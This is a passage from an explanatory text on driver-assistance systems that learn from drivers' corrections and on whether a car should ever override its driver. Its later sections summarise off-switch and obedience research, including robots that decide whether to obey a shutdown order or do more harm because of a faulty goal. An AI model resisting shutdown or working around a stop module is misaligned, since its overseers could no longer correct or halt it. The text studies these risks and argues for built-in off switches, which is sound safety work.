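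Profiles also affect lane changes, where part of the risk falls on the driver behind. The UN formula for the gap to an approaching vehicle does not allow a smaller gap when the driver is in a hurry, and a speed profile should not either. Mad Max can reasonably make the car look for a faster lane more often than Sloth does, but both should require the same gap before the car moves over.

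## Learning preferences from the driver's corrections

A driver who speeds up through the same bend every morning is expressing a preference, much like one who picks a driving style from a menu. Most driver assistance systems don't save the correction, so the driver has to repeat it the next day. Carmakers have begun to build systems that do save it. Learning from these corrections is difficult because a press on the pedal shows that the driver disliked what the car was doing, but only roughly what the driver wanted instead.

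### Why copying the driver fails

Suppose a car slows down too early for a village. The driver takes a moment to notice, presses the accelerator, gains a little too much speed and lets go, so the car has to brake harder to meet the limit. If the car replayed a recording of this drive the next day, it would again slow too early, speed up too much and brake hard, which the driver doesn't want.

The driver takes time to react, so the fault began before the press. The driver also had to make up for speed the car had already lost, and so pressed harder than would have been necessary if the car had driven well from the start.

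*Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) draws on Expert Intervention Learning, a robotics method in which a person takes over whenever the robot goes wrong. The method treats the robot's behavior just before a takeover as part of the mistake, and everything the person let pass as good enough.

Most earlier attempts to personalise cruise control didn't use drivers' corrections. Engineers recorded people driving manually, built a model of their style and checked how closely the model matched the recordings. Schwager and colleagues point out that a close match doesn't show that drivers like the result, since some people want their car to drive more gently than they do. Corrections made while the system is running are better evidence of what drivers want from it.

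### The Porsche algorithm

The team, most of them at Porsche, used the same kind of speed assistant as in the 2024 commuting study. Their algorithm changes the speed curve only where the driver intervened. An earlier analysis of the commutes had shown that drivers kept correcting the car in a few bends but not in similar ones, so a general instruction to "drive faster in bends" would have been wrong.

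The algorithm starts from a recording of the car's speed at each point along the road. It takes the section where the driver was pressing a pedal and stretches it backwards:

*d*′(*i*) = *d*(*i*) − *a* × (*d*(*n*) − *d*(*i*))

Here *d*(*i*) is the position of a recorded point, *d*(*n*) is the place where the driver let go, and *d*′(*i*) is the point's new position. The team set *a* to 0.5 after studying recordings from earlier trials, so the start of the press moves back by half the length of the press, while the end stays where it was. To keep a long press from affecting too much of the road before it, the start can move back by no more than three seconds of driving. At a steady speed, this cap matters only for presses longer than six seconds. The algorithm also stretches presses less around sharp bends.

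Moving the start to an earlier point usually creates a jump in speed, because the car was going at a different speed there. The algorithm removes the jump by adding the difference to the first recorded speed and less and less to the later ones, until it adds nothing at the point of release.

The algorithm then averages this adjusted curve with the system's own speed curve, to compensate for the driver's overreaction, and smooths the result. The car uses the new curve on the next drive. If the driver corrects it again, the algorithm repeats the process starting from the new curve.

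Suppose the limit falls from 100 to 60 km/h at the 320-metre mark, and the car slows gradually to pass the sign at 60. It is doing 80 at the 170-metre mark and 76 at 200 metres, where the driver presses the accelerator. By 260 metres the car is back at 80, and the driver releases the pedal.

The press lasted 60 metres, so its start moves back 30 metres, to the 170-metre mark. That is about 1.4 seconds of driving, well within the cap. The car was going 4 km/h faster there than when the driver pressed the pedal, so the algorithm adds 4 km/h at the start, fading to nothing at 260 metres. Before smoothing, the speeds in km/h are:

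| Position | System's plan | Driver's recording | Stretched and aligned | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 m | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 200 m | 76 | 76 | 80 | 78 |
| 230 m | 72 | 78 | 80 | 76 |
| 260 m | 68 | 80 | 80 | 74 |

The stretched curve no longer has the dip seen in the recording. It suggests that the driver wanted to hold 80 km/h and slow down later, which is a sensible interpretation of the pedal press. The new plan is halfway between the old plan and this curve. If the driver keeps asking for 80 km/h at the 260-metre mark, the difference between the planned and requested speeds there shrinks from 12 km/h to 6 after one drive, 3 after two and 1.5 after three.

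The algorithm treats the set speed differently. If the driver raises it by 10 km/h, the car adds the full 10 km/h on the next drive. If the driver made the change shortly after a new speed limit, the car applies it to the whole section of road with that limit. The driver chose an exact speed, so there is no overshoot to average out. But copying the full change also makes the set speed the quickest way to teach the car to exceed the limit.

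### The simulator study

Schwager and colleagues tested the algorithm with 43 regular users of driver assistance. They drove in a simulator on a moving platform, along 4.5 km of winding country road with a small village. Each drive took about three and a half minutes.

After two practice drives, each participant used the ordinary system for three drives, correcting it freely on the first two and not correcting it on the third. They then did the same with the adaptive system, which had already learned from their second drive with the ordinary one. They filled in questionnaires after each set of three drives.

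Average satisfaction with the system rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Of the 43 participants, 34 rated the adaptive version higher, six rated it lower and three gave both the same score. On questions about speed alone, such as how the car took bends or slowed for a lower limit, the average rose more, from 3.06 to 4.14, and 40 participants preferred the adaptive version.

The team also measured the share of driving time during which a correction was in effect, which fell from 55 to 23 per cent. It fell from 22 to 12 per cent for the pedals alone, and from 40 to 12 per cent for changes to the set speed. The pedal figure is the better guide to how much work drivers saved, because changing the set speed takes only a flick of a lever but counts as a correction for as long as the change stays in force.

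Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but the adaptive system may not explain all of them. Every participant used it second, when they knew the road and the simulator better. The team could not reverse the order in the hour available, because the adaptive system needed earlier corrections to learn from. Participants also knew that the systems adjusted to their preferences in some way, so they may have expected an improvement.

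The study also didn't test a version that was faster for everyone. Many drivers in the commuting study wanted more speed in the same kinds of places. If one improved speed curve would have pleased most of the 43 participants, Porsche could get much of the benefit without learning anything about individuals. A fairer test would compare each driver's learned curve with the average of everyone else's.

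Participants described the adaptive car as more natural and human, but many complained that it gave no explanation for its speed. The display could show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something it had learned. For this reason, several people who preferred its speeds still gave the ordinary system a higher overall score. They suggested adding an icon or a short text to the dashboard.

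The other complaint was that the algorithm learned from every intervention, including accidental ones, which the people affected found irritating to undo. Averaging partly explains the irritation. If the car has learned to go 6 km/h too fast somewhere, a correction removes only about half of the error, so the driver has to repeat it on later trips. Braking also switches the system off, so the driver has to restart it after each of those corrections.

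### Predicting one driver's overtakes

A system that remembers places can handle bends and villages, but not a slow lorry, which could be anywhere. In the French motorway study described earlier, Xu and colleagues therefore tried to predict the driver's wishes from the traffic. Earlier researchers had used overrides to adjust a single number, such as the preferred following gap, but this team wanted to predict how the driver would accelerate over the whole overtake.

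The team used 140 of the 223 overtakes. The driver did 88 of these manually and overrode cruise control with the accelerator in the other 52. The team left out every overtake that cruise control handled without the driver's help. A computer sorted the 140 into three patterns by the shape of their acceleration curves. The average curve peaked at about 0.15 metres per second squared in the strongest pattern and 0.08 in the moderate one, and stayed almost flat in the third. Even the strongest pattern is gentle, since ten seconds at its peak would add only about 5 km/h.

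The flat pattern mostly came from "flying" overtakes, in which the car arrives behind the slower vehicle with enough speed to go straight past. The pattern accounted for 61 of the 88 manual overtakes but only 3 of the 52 overrides. Part of this contrast comes from leaving out the overtakes in which the driver accepted what cruise control did. But it also suggests that a driver who plans ahead rarely needs to accelerate hard, while one whose cruise control has already slowed down behind a lorry has to regain speed. The hard press may show how the driver gets out of a situation they would have avoided when driving manually.

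The prediction has two stages. A classifier made of many decision trees first chooses one of the three patterns, using 11 measurements from just before the overtake, such as the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The most important measurement was how far the car was below its target speed. A small neural network then predicts how this overtake will differ from the pattern's average curve and adds that difference to the curve.

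The classifier chose the right pattern in 89 per cent of the test cases, compared with about 46 per cent for always guessing the most common pattern. The team held back a fifth of the data for testing, so the 89 per cent corresponds to 25 correct answers out of 28, and the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 73 and 96 per cent. The neural network reduced the average error by only about 5 per cent compared with using the pattern's average curve alone.

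The team also applied the model to overtakes from the trip on which the driver was not allowed to touch the pedals. The predicted acceleration started earlier than cruise control's and added about as much speed as the driver's overrides, but with a lower peak and fewer jerks. This is better than copying the overrides exactly, because the driver would get the same speed without having to press the pedal late and hard.

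One driver is enough to show that a person's overrides can follow a pattern that a car could detect in advance. But another driver might have a different number of patterns, or press the accelerator for reasons that the 11 measurements miss. The driver in this study also made only one trip in each condition, in light traffic, and never rode in a car that used the predictions, so we don't know whether the driver would have stopped pressing the pedal in such a car. The team has started a simulator study in which the driver and the model can respond to each other.

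### What Tesla has announced and released

Elon Musk wrote on 17 June 2026 that future versions of FSD would remember where drivers like to park at home, at work and at school, according to LatestLY's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Update* (2026). He called parking at the destination "by far the biggest reason" that people now intervene.

In July, after an owner complained that FSD often left the carpool lane or the fast lane too early, Musk made a much broader promise. He replied that the car would gradually remember what drivers do and adapt to each person's preferences, Sina Auto reported in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了* (2026). Musk did not explain how, and Tesla had not said whether people who share a car would have separate preferences, or whether the learning would happen in the car or on Tesla's servers.

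The Summer Update, which began reaching cars later that month, covered part of this. Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* describes navigation that learns the driver's routine. The release note in Teslascope's *Update Rollout* specifies that navigation now prioritizes routes the driver has taken before. Tesla adds that the location data is anonymous to the company and not linked to the vehicle.

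A reviewer at Teslarati suspected that FSD was already using learned preferences in version 14.3.6. The car had turned into a local shop's side entrance, which the reviewer often used when driving manually but FSD had never tried. It had also parked several times in the reviewer's assigned space at home, although other spaces were free. The reviewer called this a hunch, and Tesla did not confirm it. FSD had sometimes used the assigned space before, so the turn into the shop's side entrance is the more interesting observation, but the car made that turn only once or twice.

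Version 15, released to the first US customers in November, uses the driver's parking history to choose a space, as Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. The map can also show several parking options at the destination. Version 15 also learns from other Tesla drivers when planning routes, for now only at the start and end of a trip. The routes therefore partly reflect what most drivers do, which may not help someone with an unusual reason for going another way.

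Nedelea also describes a drive by Sawyer Merritt, who follows Tesla closely. Merritt could see which parking space FSD had chosen, but tapping a different one had no effect. He had to take over, select the space and start FSD again. Letting the driver choose by tapping would be quicker and would give the car clearer evidence of which space the driver wants, because a driver who takes over in a car park may just be avoiding a trolley.

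The most explicit learning rule in version 15 stops the car from slowing down at a speed camera once the driver has cancelled the slowdown there twice. Drivers can later delete the cameras that the car has remembered, according to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, a Turkish newspaper article, and Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026) gives the menu for this. The learning method is well designed because one slip isn't enough, the lesson applies to one place, and the driver can undo it, but it is much less clear that a car should learn to pass speed cameras faster.

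The release notes do not mention learning which lanes a driver prefers, which was the complaint that prompted Musk's promise in July.

### Learning to speed

In the 2024 commuting study, nearly three in ten interventions took the car over the speed limit, so a car that learns from corrections will learn to speed unless something prevents it. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber noted in *Tesla'lar artık sahibine benzeyecek* that Musk had not said whether FSD would filter out habits such as speeding and weaving through traffic.

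Averaging each correction with the current learned speed slows the car's drift toward speeding but doesn't stop it. If a driver keeps pressing the accelerator to reach 45 km/h in a 30 km/h school zone, the learned speed rises from 30 to 37.5, then to about 41 and 43. The driver may then no longer bother to press the pedal, and the car exceeds the limit without any input.

Learning from corrections can turn even a lawful preference into a small offence. In the example above, the driver wanted to slow down later but still obey the new limit. If the car slowed at a gentle 1 metre per second squared after the driver let go at 80 km/h, it would pass the 60 sign at about 70. Averaging that with the originally planned 60 gives 65, so on the next drive the car would plan to pass the sign at 5 km/h over the limit.

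A learned speed could also undo the daily reset of FSD's speed margin in Europe. If the car reused yesterday's speeds, a driver who wanted to speed would not have to choose the margin again.

### Learning from slips, traffic and other people

Just over half of the interventions in the commuting study came from personal preference, so a car that learned from all of them would mistake nearly half for preferences when they were not. This mattered less in the simulator because the road had no situations that the system could not handle.

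A car can ignore most accidental corrections by waiting for repeated ones. Suppose a driver presses the accelerator by accident on one in 50 passes through a bend, and the car changes its speed only after corrections on at least three of the last five passes. The chance of at least three accidental presses in any five passes is about one in 13,000. A driver who wants more speed, and presses on four passes out of five, would reach three corrections in five passes 94 per cent of the time.

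That calculation treats the slips as independent, but some are not. An awkward seating position could cause the same slip every day. Repetition also doesn't show whether the driver is expressing a preference or responding to traffic. A driver may brake at the same red light on most mornings without wanting the car to slow down there when the light is green.

Shared cars cause a different problem. Suppose a car takes a bend at 60 km/h, but one member of a couple wants 70 and the other wants 50. If they drive on alternate days and the car averages each correction with its current plan, the planned speed will settle into a cycle of about 63 after one person's drive and 57 after the other's. Each will have to keep undoing the other's corrections. Storing each person's preferences separately would solve this, as long as the car can identify the driver. A key or phone is weak evidence of who is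 driving, because people borrow them.

### What silence means

Expert Intervention Learning treats the absence of a correction as approval. This is reasonable for an expert watching a robot closely, but a commuter may fail to correct the car because they are tired, distracted or resigned to its habits. Xu and colleagues instead ignored overtakes that the driver accepted without pressing the pedal, reasoning that only a press reveals the acceleration the driver wants. This avoids mistaking inaction for approval, but leaves the model with no examples of cruise control choosing the right acceleration.

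A driver's silence is stronger evidence of approval when the driver readily corrects choices they dislike. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the driver dislikes the lane the car has chosen. If they correct half of the choices they dislike and none of the others, three trips in that lane without a correction reduce the chance to 11 per cent. If they correct only one in ten of the choices they dislike, it falls only to 42 per cent.

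Silence is also least reliable as a sign of approval when the stakes are highest. A driver who has stopped watching the road will not object to anything, including a speed that has gradually increased over several weeks. A car with a driver-facing camera should therefore treat the absence of a correction as approval only if the driver was watching, and even then should give it less weight than a correction.

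### Drifting away from what the maker tested

Each update may be small, but they add up. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, sideways acceleration is 2.8 metres per second squared at 60 km/h and 4.3 at 75. A driver could teach the car the higher speed over a few dry weeks. Tyres have ample grip for that speed on a dry road but much less to spare in heavy rain, and a memory that stores only a place and a speed does not account for the rain.

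The Porsche algorithm's precaution for sharp bends does not prevent this. Stretching a press less keeps the extra speed from starting too early, but the averaging still applies to the speed itself. The carmaker may have tested the original speed curve thoroughly, but it can't test every curve its customers might create.

Such a fault could become harder to notice as the car needs fewer corrections, because the driver is likely to pay less attention. A bad lesson can then go uncorrected for longer, so a low intervention rate is a poor measure of safety on its own.

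### Limits, filters and a way to forget

The most important safeguard is a set of limits that learning can't change. Once the car has estimated the speed its driver wants, it should plan for the lowest of three speeds: that estimate, the legal limit including any permitted margin, and the highest safe speed for the bend in the current weather. This check has to come after the learning, or a long series of small corrections could push the planned speed above the limits. Xu and colleagues plan something similar. They intend to use their predictions to adjust existing cruise control, for example by shortening the following gap, while keeping its safety barriers.

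Hard limits will sometimes be wrong. If the map gives a limit of 50 on a road where it is really 80, the driver will have to press the accelerator every day, and the car will not learn from it. The car should still obey each press. The carmaker can also look for places where many drivers make the same correction, which Sina Auto suggests as a way to find faults in the software. It would have to check the speed limit sign before changing anything, because the drivers may all be speeding.

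Another safeguard is to work out the reason for an intervention before learning from it. Schwager and colleagues propose first using a classifier to separate corrections the driver had to make from those that were a matter of taste, then searching for places where the same driver makes the same voluntary correction over several drives. In earlier work, the group found that neural networks could tell the two kinds apart in recorded data. The car can do this analysis after it has parked, whereas a system judging a possible pedal error has only a fraction of a second. The car can also discard a correction when in doubt, and at worst the driver may have to repeat it.

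Drivers could state the reason for a correction, but those using Tesla's menu of reasons soon tired of being asked. A reviewer at Teslarati expects that Tesla's software will now work out the cause without them. It would be better to ask rarely, and about something specific. After three similar corrections, a parked car could offer to take a particular bend 5 km/h faster from now on. The driver could accept, decline, or say that somebody else made the corrections.

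Speech may make this easier. Tesla's Summer Update lets drivers change driving settings by talking to the company's AI assistant, Grok, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Summer Update begins rolling out* (2026). A spoken instruction can convey information that a pedal can't. "Use the side entrance when I come here after work" specifies the place, the time and that the preference applies to future trips. If the driver only steers into the entrance once, the car has to infer all three. But the car could mishear an instruction or apply it too widely, so it should repeat its interpretation to the driver before saving it. An instruction to drive faster should also have the same limits as a learned speed.

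Drivers need to see what the car has learned. The simulator participants wanted a dashboard notice when a learned speed was in use. The notice should appear before the car uses that speed, so that the driver isn't surprised. A list on the map could show each learned speed, route and parking space, with the date and the driver it came from. Deleting an entry should immediately restore the maker's original behaviour, so that the driver doesn't need a week of commuting to undo one accidental press.

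## Who should have the last word

A car that has learned its driver's preferences will conflict with the driver less often, but some conflicts will remain. People who study automation disagree about who should decide in those cases. Some say it should always be the driver. Others would let the car refuse within fixed limits. A third group would make the car's obedience depend on the input, the stakes and the evidence about the driver. Aircraft makers were arguing about this long before cars could steer themselves.

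### The driver always decides

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) make a general case for the driver's side of the argument in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They drew fourteen design rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after practitioners tried them. Under one rule, "Defer to People", users must be able to take full control of a system because they are responsible for what it does, even while the automation is in control.

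They also argue that automation can't reliably detect when its own picture of the world is wrong, so somebody outside it has to notice. They give the example of a self-driving car with mud on its sensors, which may register obstacles on a clear road. Phantom braking is the same problem, and a driver who presses the accelerator corrects the error.

Jalaeian and colleagues also rank how forcefully a machine can intervene, from doing nothing or displaying information, through highlighting, recommending or interrupting, to stopping the user's work or taking over. They advise designers to make the machine intervene no more forcefully than necessary, because a forceful intervention does more damage when it is wrong. An alarm that sounds while the car obeys the accelerator is well below the top of this scale, and Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion is at the top.

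They use the Boeing 737 Max as an example of what happens without deference. Its flight software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to regain control, and two crashes killed 346 people. Yet Boeing's stated philosophy was that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority" (Boeing, 2000). A company's general philosophy therefore doesn't guarantee how a particular function will behave, and a carmaker that promises drivers the last word would have to check each feature separately.

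Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that their rules still need testing in practice. The argument from responsibility is stronger for some inputs than for others. It would be unfair to blame pilots for a dive they were trying to stop, so a person responsible for a machine needs a way to stop it, but that doesn't entitle them to make it do anything they want. A driver is also responsible to the people on the pavement, which is a reason to limit what the accelerator can do beside them. The argument doesn't apply if the driver in Katy had passed out, because the driver was then making no decision that the car could defer to.

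### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Young, Stanton and Harris, in *Driving automation*, compare two ways of limiting a pilot. Airbus uses hard limits. Its computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or pulling more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), even in an emergency. Boeing chose soft limits for its 777. As the pilot approaches a limit, the aircraft gives warnings and the controls become heavier (Aviation Today, 1999), but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

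Hard limits help a pilot who panics. After a collision warning, a frightened pilot may pull the nose up so steeply that the aircraft stalls. If the pilot pulls that hard in an Airbus, the aircraft adds all available thrust and climbs without stalling, so the pilot doesn't have to judge how hard to pull while frightened.

But a fixed limit may be wrong for a particular situation. Aviation Today points out that an aircraft's structure has a 50 per cent safety margin, so one limited to 2.5 g should survive about 3.75 g. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 30,000 feet after an engine failure. The crew recovered by exceeding the normal limits, which damaged the aircraft but injured only a few people. Young and colleagues argue that hard limits would have made the recovery impossible, though they concede that such a system might have prevented the dive. In Bilbao in 2001, an Airbus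 A320's protection system stopped the crew from abandoning a landing in turbulence. The aircraft hit the runway hard, but nobody died.

Young and colleagues also counted major accidents over about 20 years. Six of the 12 Airbus accidents and three of the 13 Boeing ones involved a mismatch between the crew and the automation. They take this as support for soft limits, but admit that they did not adjust for the number of aircraft or flights.

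The support is weak. Counting deaths instead of accidents reverses the ranking, because the three Boeing accidents killed 478 people and the six Airbus accidents killed 191. At least three of the Airbus crews were confused about what the autopilot was doing, which is a different problem from a computer blocking a pilot's command. The count also ends before the 737 Max crashes.

### Why roads are different

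Cars already have some hard automation. Anti-lock brakes release a locking wheel no matter how hard the driver presses the pedal, and hardly anyone objects. Young and colleagues explain that this works because the system responds to what the wheels are doing, and the driver's reason for braking makes no difference. They conclude that hard limits suit only functions of this kind.

A speed limiter is not such a function. Suppose a driver on a road with an 80 km/h limit is overtaking a lorry doing 70 and needs another 40 metres to get clear. At 80 km/h this takes 14 seconds, during which an oncoming car also doing 80 covers 320 metres. At 100 km/h it would take about 5 seconds, and the oncoming car would cover 107 metres. A limiter that held the car at 80 could cause a head-on collision. The driver shouldn't have started to overtake with so little room, but the limiter would remove the best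 way to avoid a crash.

Young and colleagues reject an override switch for this case because drivers would take too long to find it. They note that others had rejected a stiffer pedal because drivers could push through it. The European Union now accepts a stiffer pedal for its speed assistance, and the overtaking example shows why letting drivers push through it is also an advantage.

Cars differ from aircraft in ways that favour soft limits, because a car's software is more likely to misjudge the situation. An engineer can calculate the load that will bend a wing, and air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, but no similar calculation can predict whether a cyclist is about to swerve.

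Training supports the opposite conclusion, because a designer can assume much less about a driver giving an order than about a pilot. Banks, Plant and Stanton, in *Driving aviation forward; Contrasting driving automation and aviation automation*, describe an airline cockpit with one pilot flying and another monitoring, each with a formally defined role. Drivers receive no formal training in their car's automation, and some have taped drink cans to the steering wheel to imitate their hands.

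Drivers also have less time than pilots. The China Airlines crew had several miles of altitude in which to try things, whereas a driver may have one second. A soft limit that a pilot can think about and push through may amount to a hard limit for a driver who needs full power immediately. But a driver with so little time is also more likely to act in panic, so neither aircraft maker's philosophy applies fully to cars.

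Banks and colleagues observe that cars mix soft and hard automation, and they class adaptive cruise control as soft and automatic emergency braking as hard. The second label is too simple, because a driver in a Tesla or a Polestar can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator firmly.

Young and colleagues propose that the driver and the car share authority, with the balance varying between parts of the driving task, and that the car keep the driver informed, as a good co-pilot would. But Young and Stanton later argued that either the human or the automation should control a task, and that anything in between causes problems. Their objection is strong when drivers can't tell whether they or the car is steering. It is weaker against a rule that gives one party control of each input at any moment, even if which party depends on the circumstances.

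### A robot that may disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) built a mathematical model in which a robot's deference depends on the evidence. They start from two examples. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when the car is going too fast in the snow, but it should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

In the model, a person orders a robot to do something, and the robot then chooses what to do. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is, and the robot learns about it from the orders. An obedient robot carries out each order. The alternative is a robot that uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever best fits that estimate.

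The person sometimes gives a bad order. The chance of ordering an option is proportional to

exp(*v* ÷ *β*)

where *v* is how good the option is for the person and *β* is how error-prone the person is. If *β* is close to zero, the person nearly always orders the best option. If it is very large, the orders are random.

Suppose a car that changes lanes on request is behind a lorry, and the next lane is clear. Overtaking is worth 2 points more than staying put to a driver in a hurry, and 4 points less to a relaxed driver. If *β* is 2, the formula implies that the hurried driver will request the lane change 73 per cent of the time, and the relaxed driver will request it by mistake 12 per cent of the time.

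Earlier trips have led the car to estimate a 90 per cent chance that this driver is relaxed. Then the driver signals. The request reduces that chance to 59.5 per cent, so the expected value of overtaking is

0.405 × 2 − 0.595 × 4 ≈ −1.6

Staying put is worth 0, so the car declines. If the driver signals again, the chance that they are relaxed falls to about 19 per cent. Overtaking is then worth about +0.8, so the car obeys. This matches the earlier suggestion that a car should obey a repeated turn signal.

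Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on the best estimate of what a person wants does at least as well on average as an obedient one. The two always act alike only if the person never gives a bad order. Otherwise the obedient robot does worse, because it can't do better than the person commanding it. The more error-prone the person, the more the estimating robot eventually gains, but the more slowly it learns, because bad orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

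### What the proof assumes

The result depends on assumptions, several of which fit driving badly. One is that the robot serves a single person's preferences, so the example doesn't account for the driver coming up behind in the next lane. Even a car that estimated its driver's wishes perfectly would speed past a school if the driver wanted to. The designer has to count harm to other people separately or set limits that no estimate of the driver's wishes can change.

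The formula also makes mistakes rarer the worse they are. Suppose a driver needs to brake, and pressing the accelerator instead would be 20 points worse. With *β* at 2, the driver would make that mistake once in about 22,000 attempts. If it were 40 points worse, the rate would be once in about 485 million. But real drivers don't press the right pedal more reliably because a wall is closer, and hurry or fright may make them less reliable. The model therefore suits lane changes and choices of speed much better than it suits the pedals.

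In most of the analysis, each decision is also independent of the one before, but on the road a refused lane change may mean a missed exit, and a driver who has been refused may change how they ask next time.

### When the model of the driver is wrong

A robot can also misjudge how error-prone its owner is. If the car in the example used 8 for *β* instead of 2, it would treat each request as weak evidence, and the driver would have to signal eight times before it obeyed. Milli and colleagues proved that their best robot has this weakness.

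A simpler robot avoids this problem by ignoring its prior expectations and picking whichever preferences make the driver's orders most likely. Its choices are the same whatever value it uses for *β*. In the example, it would obey the first signal, because a hurried driver is more likely to send one. It performs somewhat worse under ideal conditions but is less affected by mistaken assumptions about the driver's competence.

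The more serious fault is leaving out a reason that matters to the driver. Suppose the designer assumes that drivers care only about arriving sooner and having a smooth ride, and a driver asks to move into a slower, rougher lane to get away from a swaying trailer. No weighting of those two preferences could make that lane the better choice, so the car would refuse however often the driver asked.

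In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that simply followed orders. It is therefore safer to let the software consider too many possible reasons than too few.

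They also tested a precaution in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model would have led it to follow such orders anyway. If not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. This improved the results when the model was missing features and did not worsen them in the long run when it wasn't. They advise aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and erring on the side of obedience in the meantime.

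### Replies to the model

The model grew out of *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot can act at once or wait and let a human switch it off. The robot has reason to wait if it is unsure what the human wants and the human is fairly rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that the robot has less reason to wait when it is very certain what the human wants and knows the human is irrational. A car is in a similar position when it is confident about what a driver wants and has classed that driver as careless, which is alarming if its estimate is wrong.

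*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a rare programming error can make robots do more harm than good on average. In one example, the error reverses a sign in one robot in ten, so that the robot pursues an outcome its owner wants to avoid. Half of the faulty robots cause a loss of 50 points, and no ordinary success earns more than 2, so the average result is negative whatever orders the owner gives. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. But if the designer builds in obedience to the switch, the owner can play safe and gain 0.9 points on average.

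Carey also found a flaw in the ten-order precaution. Suppose a car's software has a single category, "stop", for both pulling onto the hard shoulder and halting in the lane. If the driver always pulls over during the trial period, the software's prediction of "stop" is correct every time. The check can't detect that the software treats the two actions as the same, so the car may halt in the lane once the software starts choosing for itself.

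His remedy is a small, simple module that detects the shutdown order and overrides everything else, and whose code engineers can verify rigorously. He adds that the rest of the system must have no incentive to work around it. For a car, this is an argument for a brake that works independently of the planner, however the car handles requests and settings.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human sees everything the machine sees. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows which operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. Old code on a new system fails, but new code on an old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks permission, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code unasked and asks only about new code, the payoff is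 1.75. Asking about everything is worse because the user, who can't see the code, turns down some that would have worked.

It has been proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely decide alone. Usually, neither the car nor its driver does. The car may have detected a motorcycle in the blind spot while the driver has seen a police officer waving traffic across. *Human Control* (2023) also addresses this gap, since one of its conditions for a preference-learning system to shut down when it should is that the system knows what the human has observed.

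Garber and colleagues also found that better communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but can make the machine defer less. Telling the driver "vehicle behind" is therefore worthwhile even if it doesn't settle who decides. Their model assumes a rational human and a single decision, and it ignores the time it takes to ask. On a motorway, asking takes a second or more, so a car has time to consult its driver about a lane change but not about an emergency stop.

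### Authority and responsibility

The choice among the three answers depends partly on who is responsible. At Level 2, the UN rules state that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control", which fits the view that the driver should decide. If a fixed limit makes the car refuse a sound input, the driver may be held responsible for a result they tried to prevent. Jalaeian and colleagues warn of a similar unfairness when people are blamed for what a system does even though they were too busy to supervise it.

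A Level 2 car can still refuse some inputs without treating its driver unfairly. If it declines a lane change, the driver can still steer into the other lane, and a speed cap on a residential street doesn't affect braking or steering. A refusal is hardest to reconcile with the driver's responsibility when it leaves the driver no way to act on their own judgement, as disconnecting the steering wheel would.

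At Level 3 the system is driving, so the argument from responsibility favors the system over the user. While it drives, the user has no duty that would justify obeying every slight movement of the steering wheel. UNECE nevertheless introduces its Level 3 rules by saying that the driver can override the system at any time, although the detailed rules let the car suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision.

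The handover is the difficult period, because a user who has looked up and taken hold of the wheel is becoming responsible again but may not yet understand the traffic. It makes sense for the car to defer more to the user as evidence of their attention increases, as the Level 3 rules already require for the steering threshold.

### Passengers who can only ask

Banks and colleagues note that fully automated cars may not need pedals or a steering wheel. Without these controls, passengers could not override the car. They could ask it to stop, go somewhere else, slow down or speed up, and the car would decide how to respond.

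A passenger who isn't driving isn't responsible for the driving, so the main argument for giving drivers the last word doesn't apply. The car should still listen to passengers, because they shouldn't have to stay in a car they want to leave, and they may notice things its sensors miss, such as a burning smell, chest pain or a threat from another passenger.

The car should defer to a request to stop more than to any other request, but it should choose the place. If someone on a motorway feels sick 2 kilometres before an exit, the car can reach it in 72 seconds at 100 km/h, which is much safer than halting in a live lane. If they report smoke, stopping on the hard shoulder is better than waiting for the exit. A passenger should therefore be able to say how urgent the stop is. The car should announce where it will stop and how soon, because a frightened passenger could open the door if the stop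 button seems to do nothing for a minute.

The car can also give a lot of weight to requests for a gentler ride, provided it doesn't obstruct traffic. A request to go faster should count only within limits that the operator has already judged safe, because the passenger can't supervise how the car then drives. A new destination is normally harmless, but if a child travelling alone asks for one, the adult who booked the trip may need to approve it. If the child is ill and asks to stop, that adult should not be able to veto the request.

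The model of obedience fits these passengers better than a driver at the pedals, because most of their requests concern preferences, mistakes are rarely urgent, and the car has time to ask what they meant. Carey's separate off switch is still worth having. The passenger can't brake if the planner fails, so the emergency stop should start a simple, well-tested stopping routine regardless of the planner's output.

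### Liability for a blocked input

If a car refuses a driver's input and somebody is hurt, the maker is not automatically liable. In the United States, a product liability claim generally requires a defect in the manufacturing, design or warnings, according to MTLR's *Driving Uncertainty* (2025), an article from a Michigan technology law review. The article describes such claims as unpromising for people injured by partly self-driving cars, given how most courts handle them.

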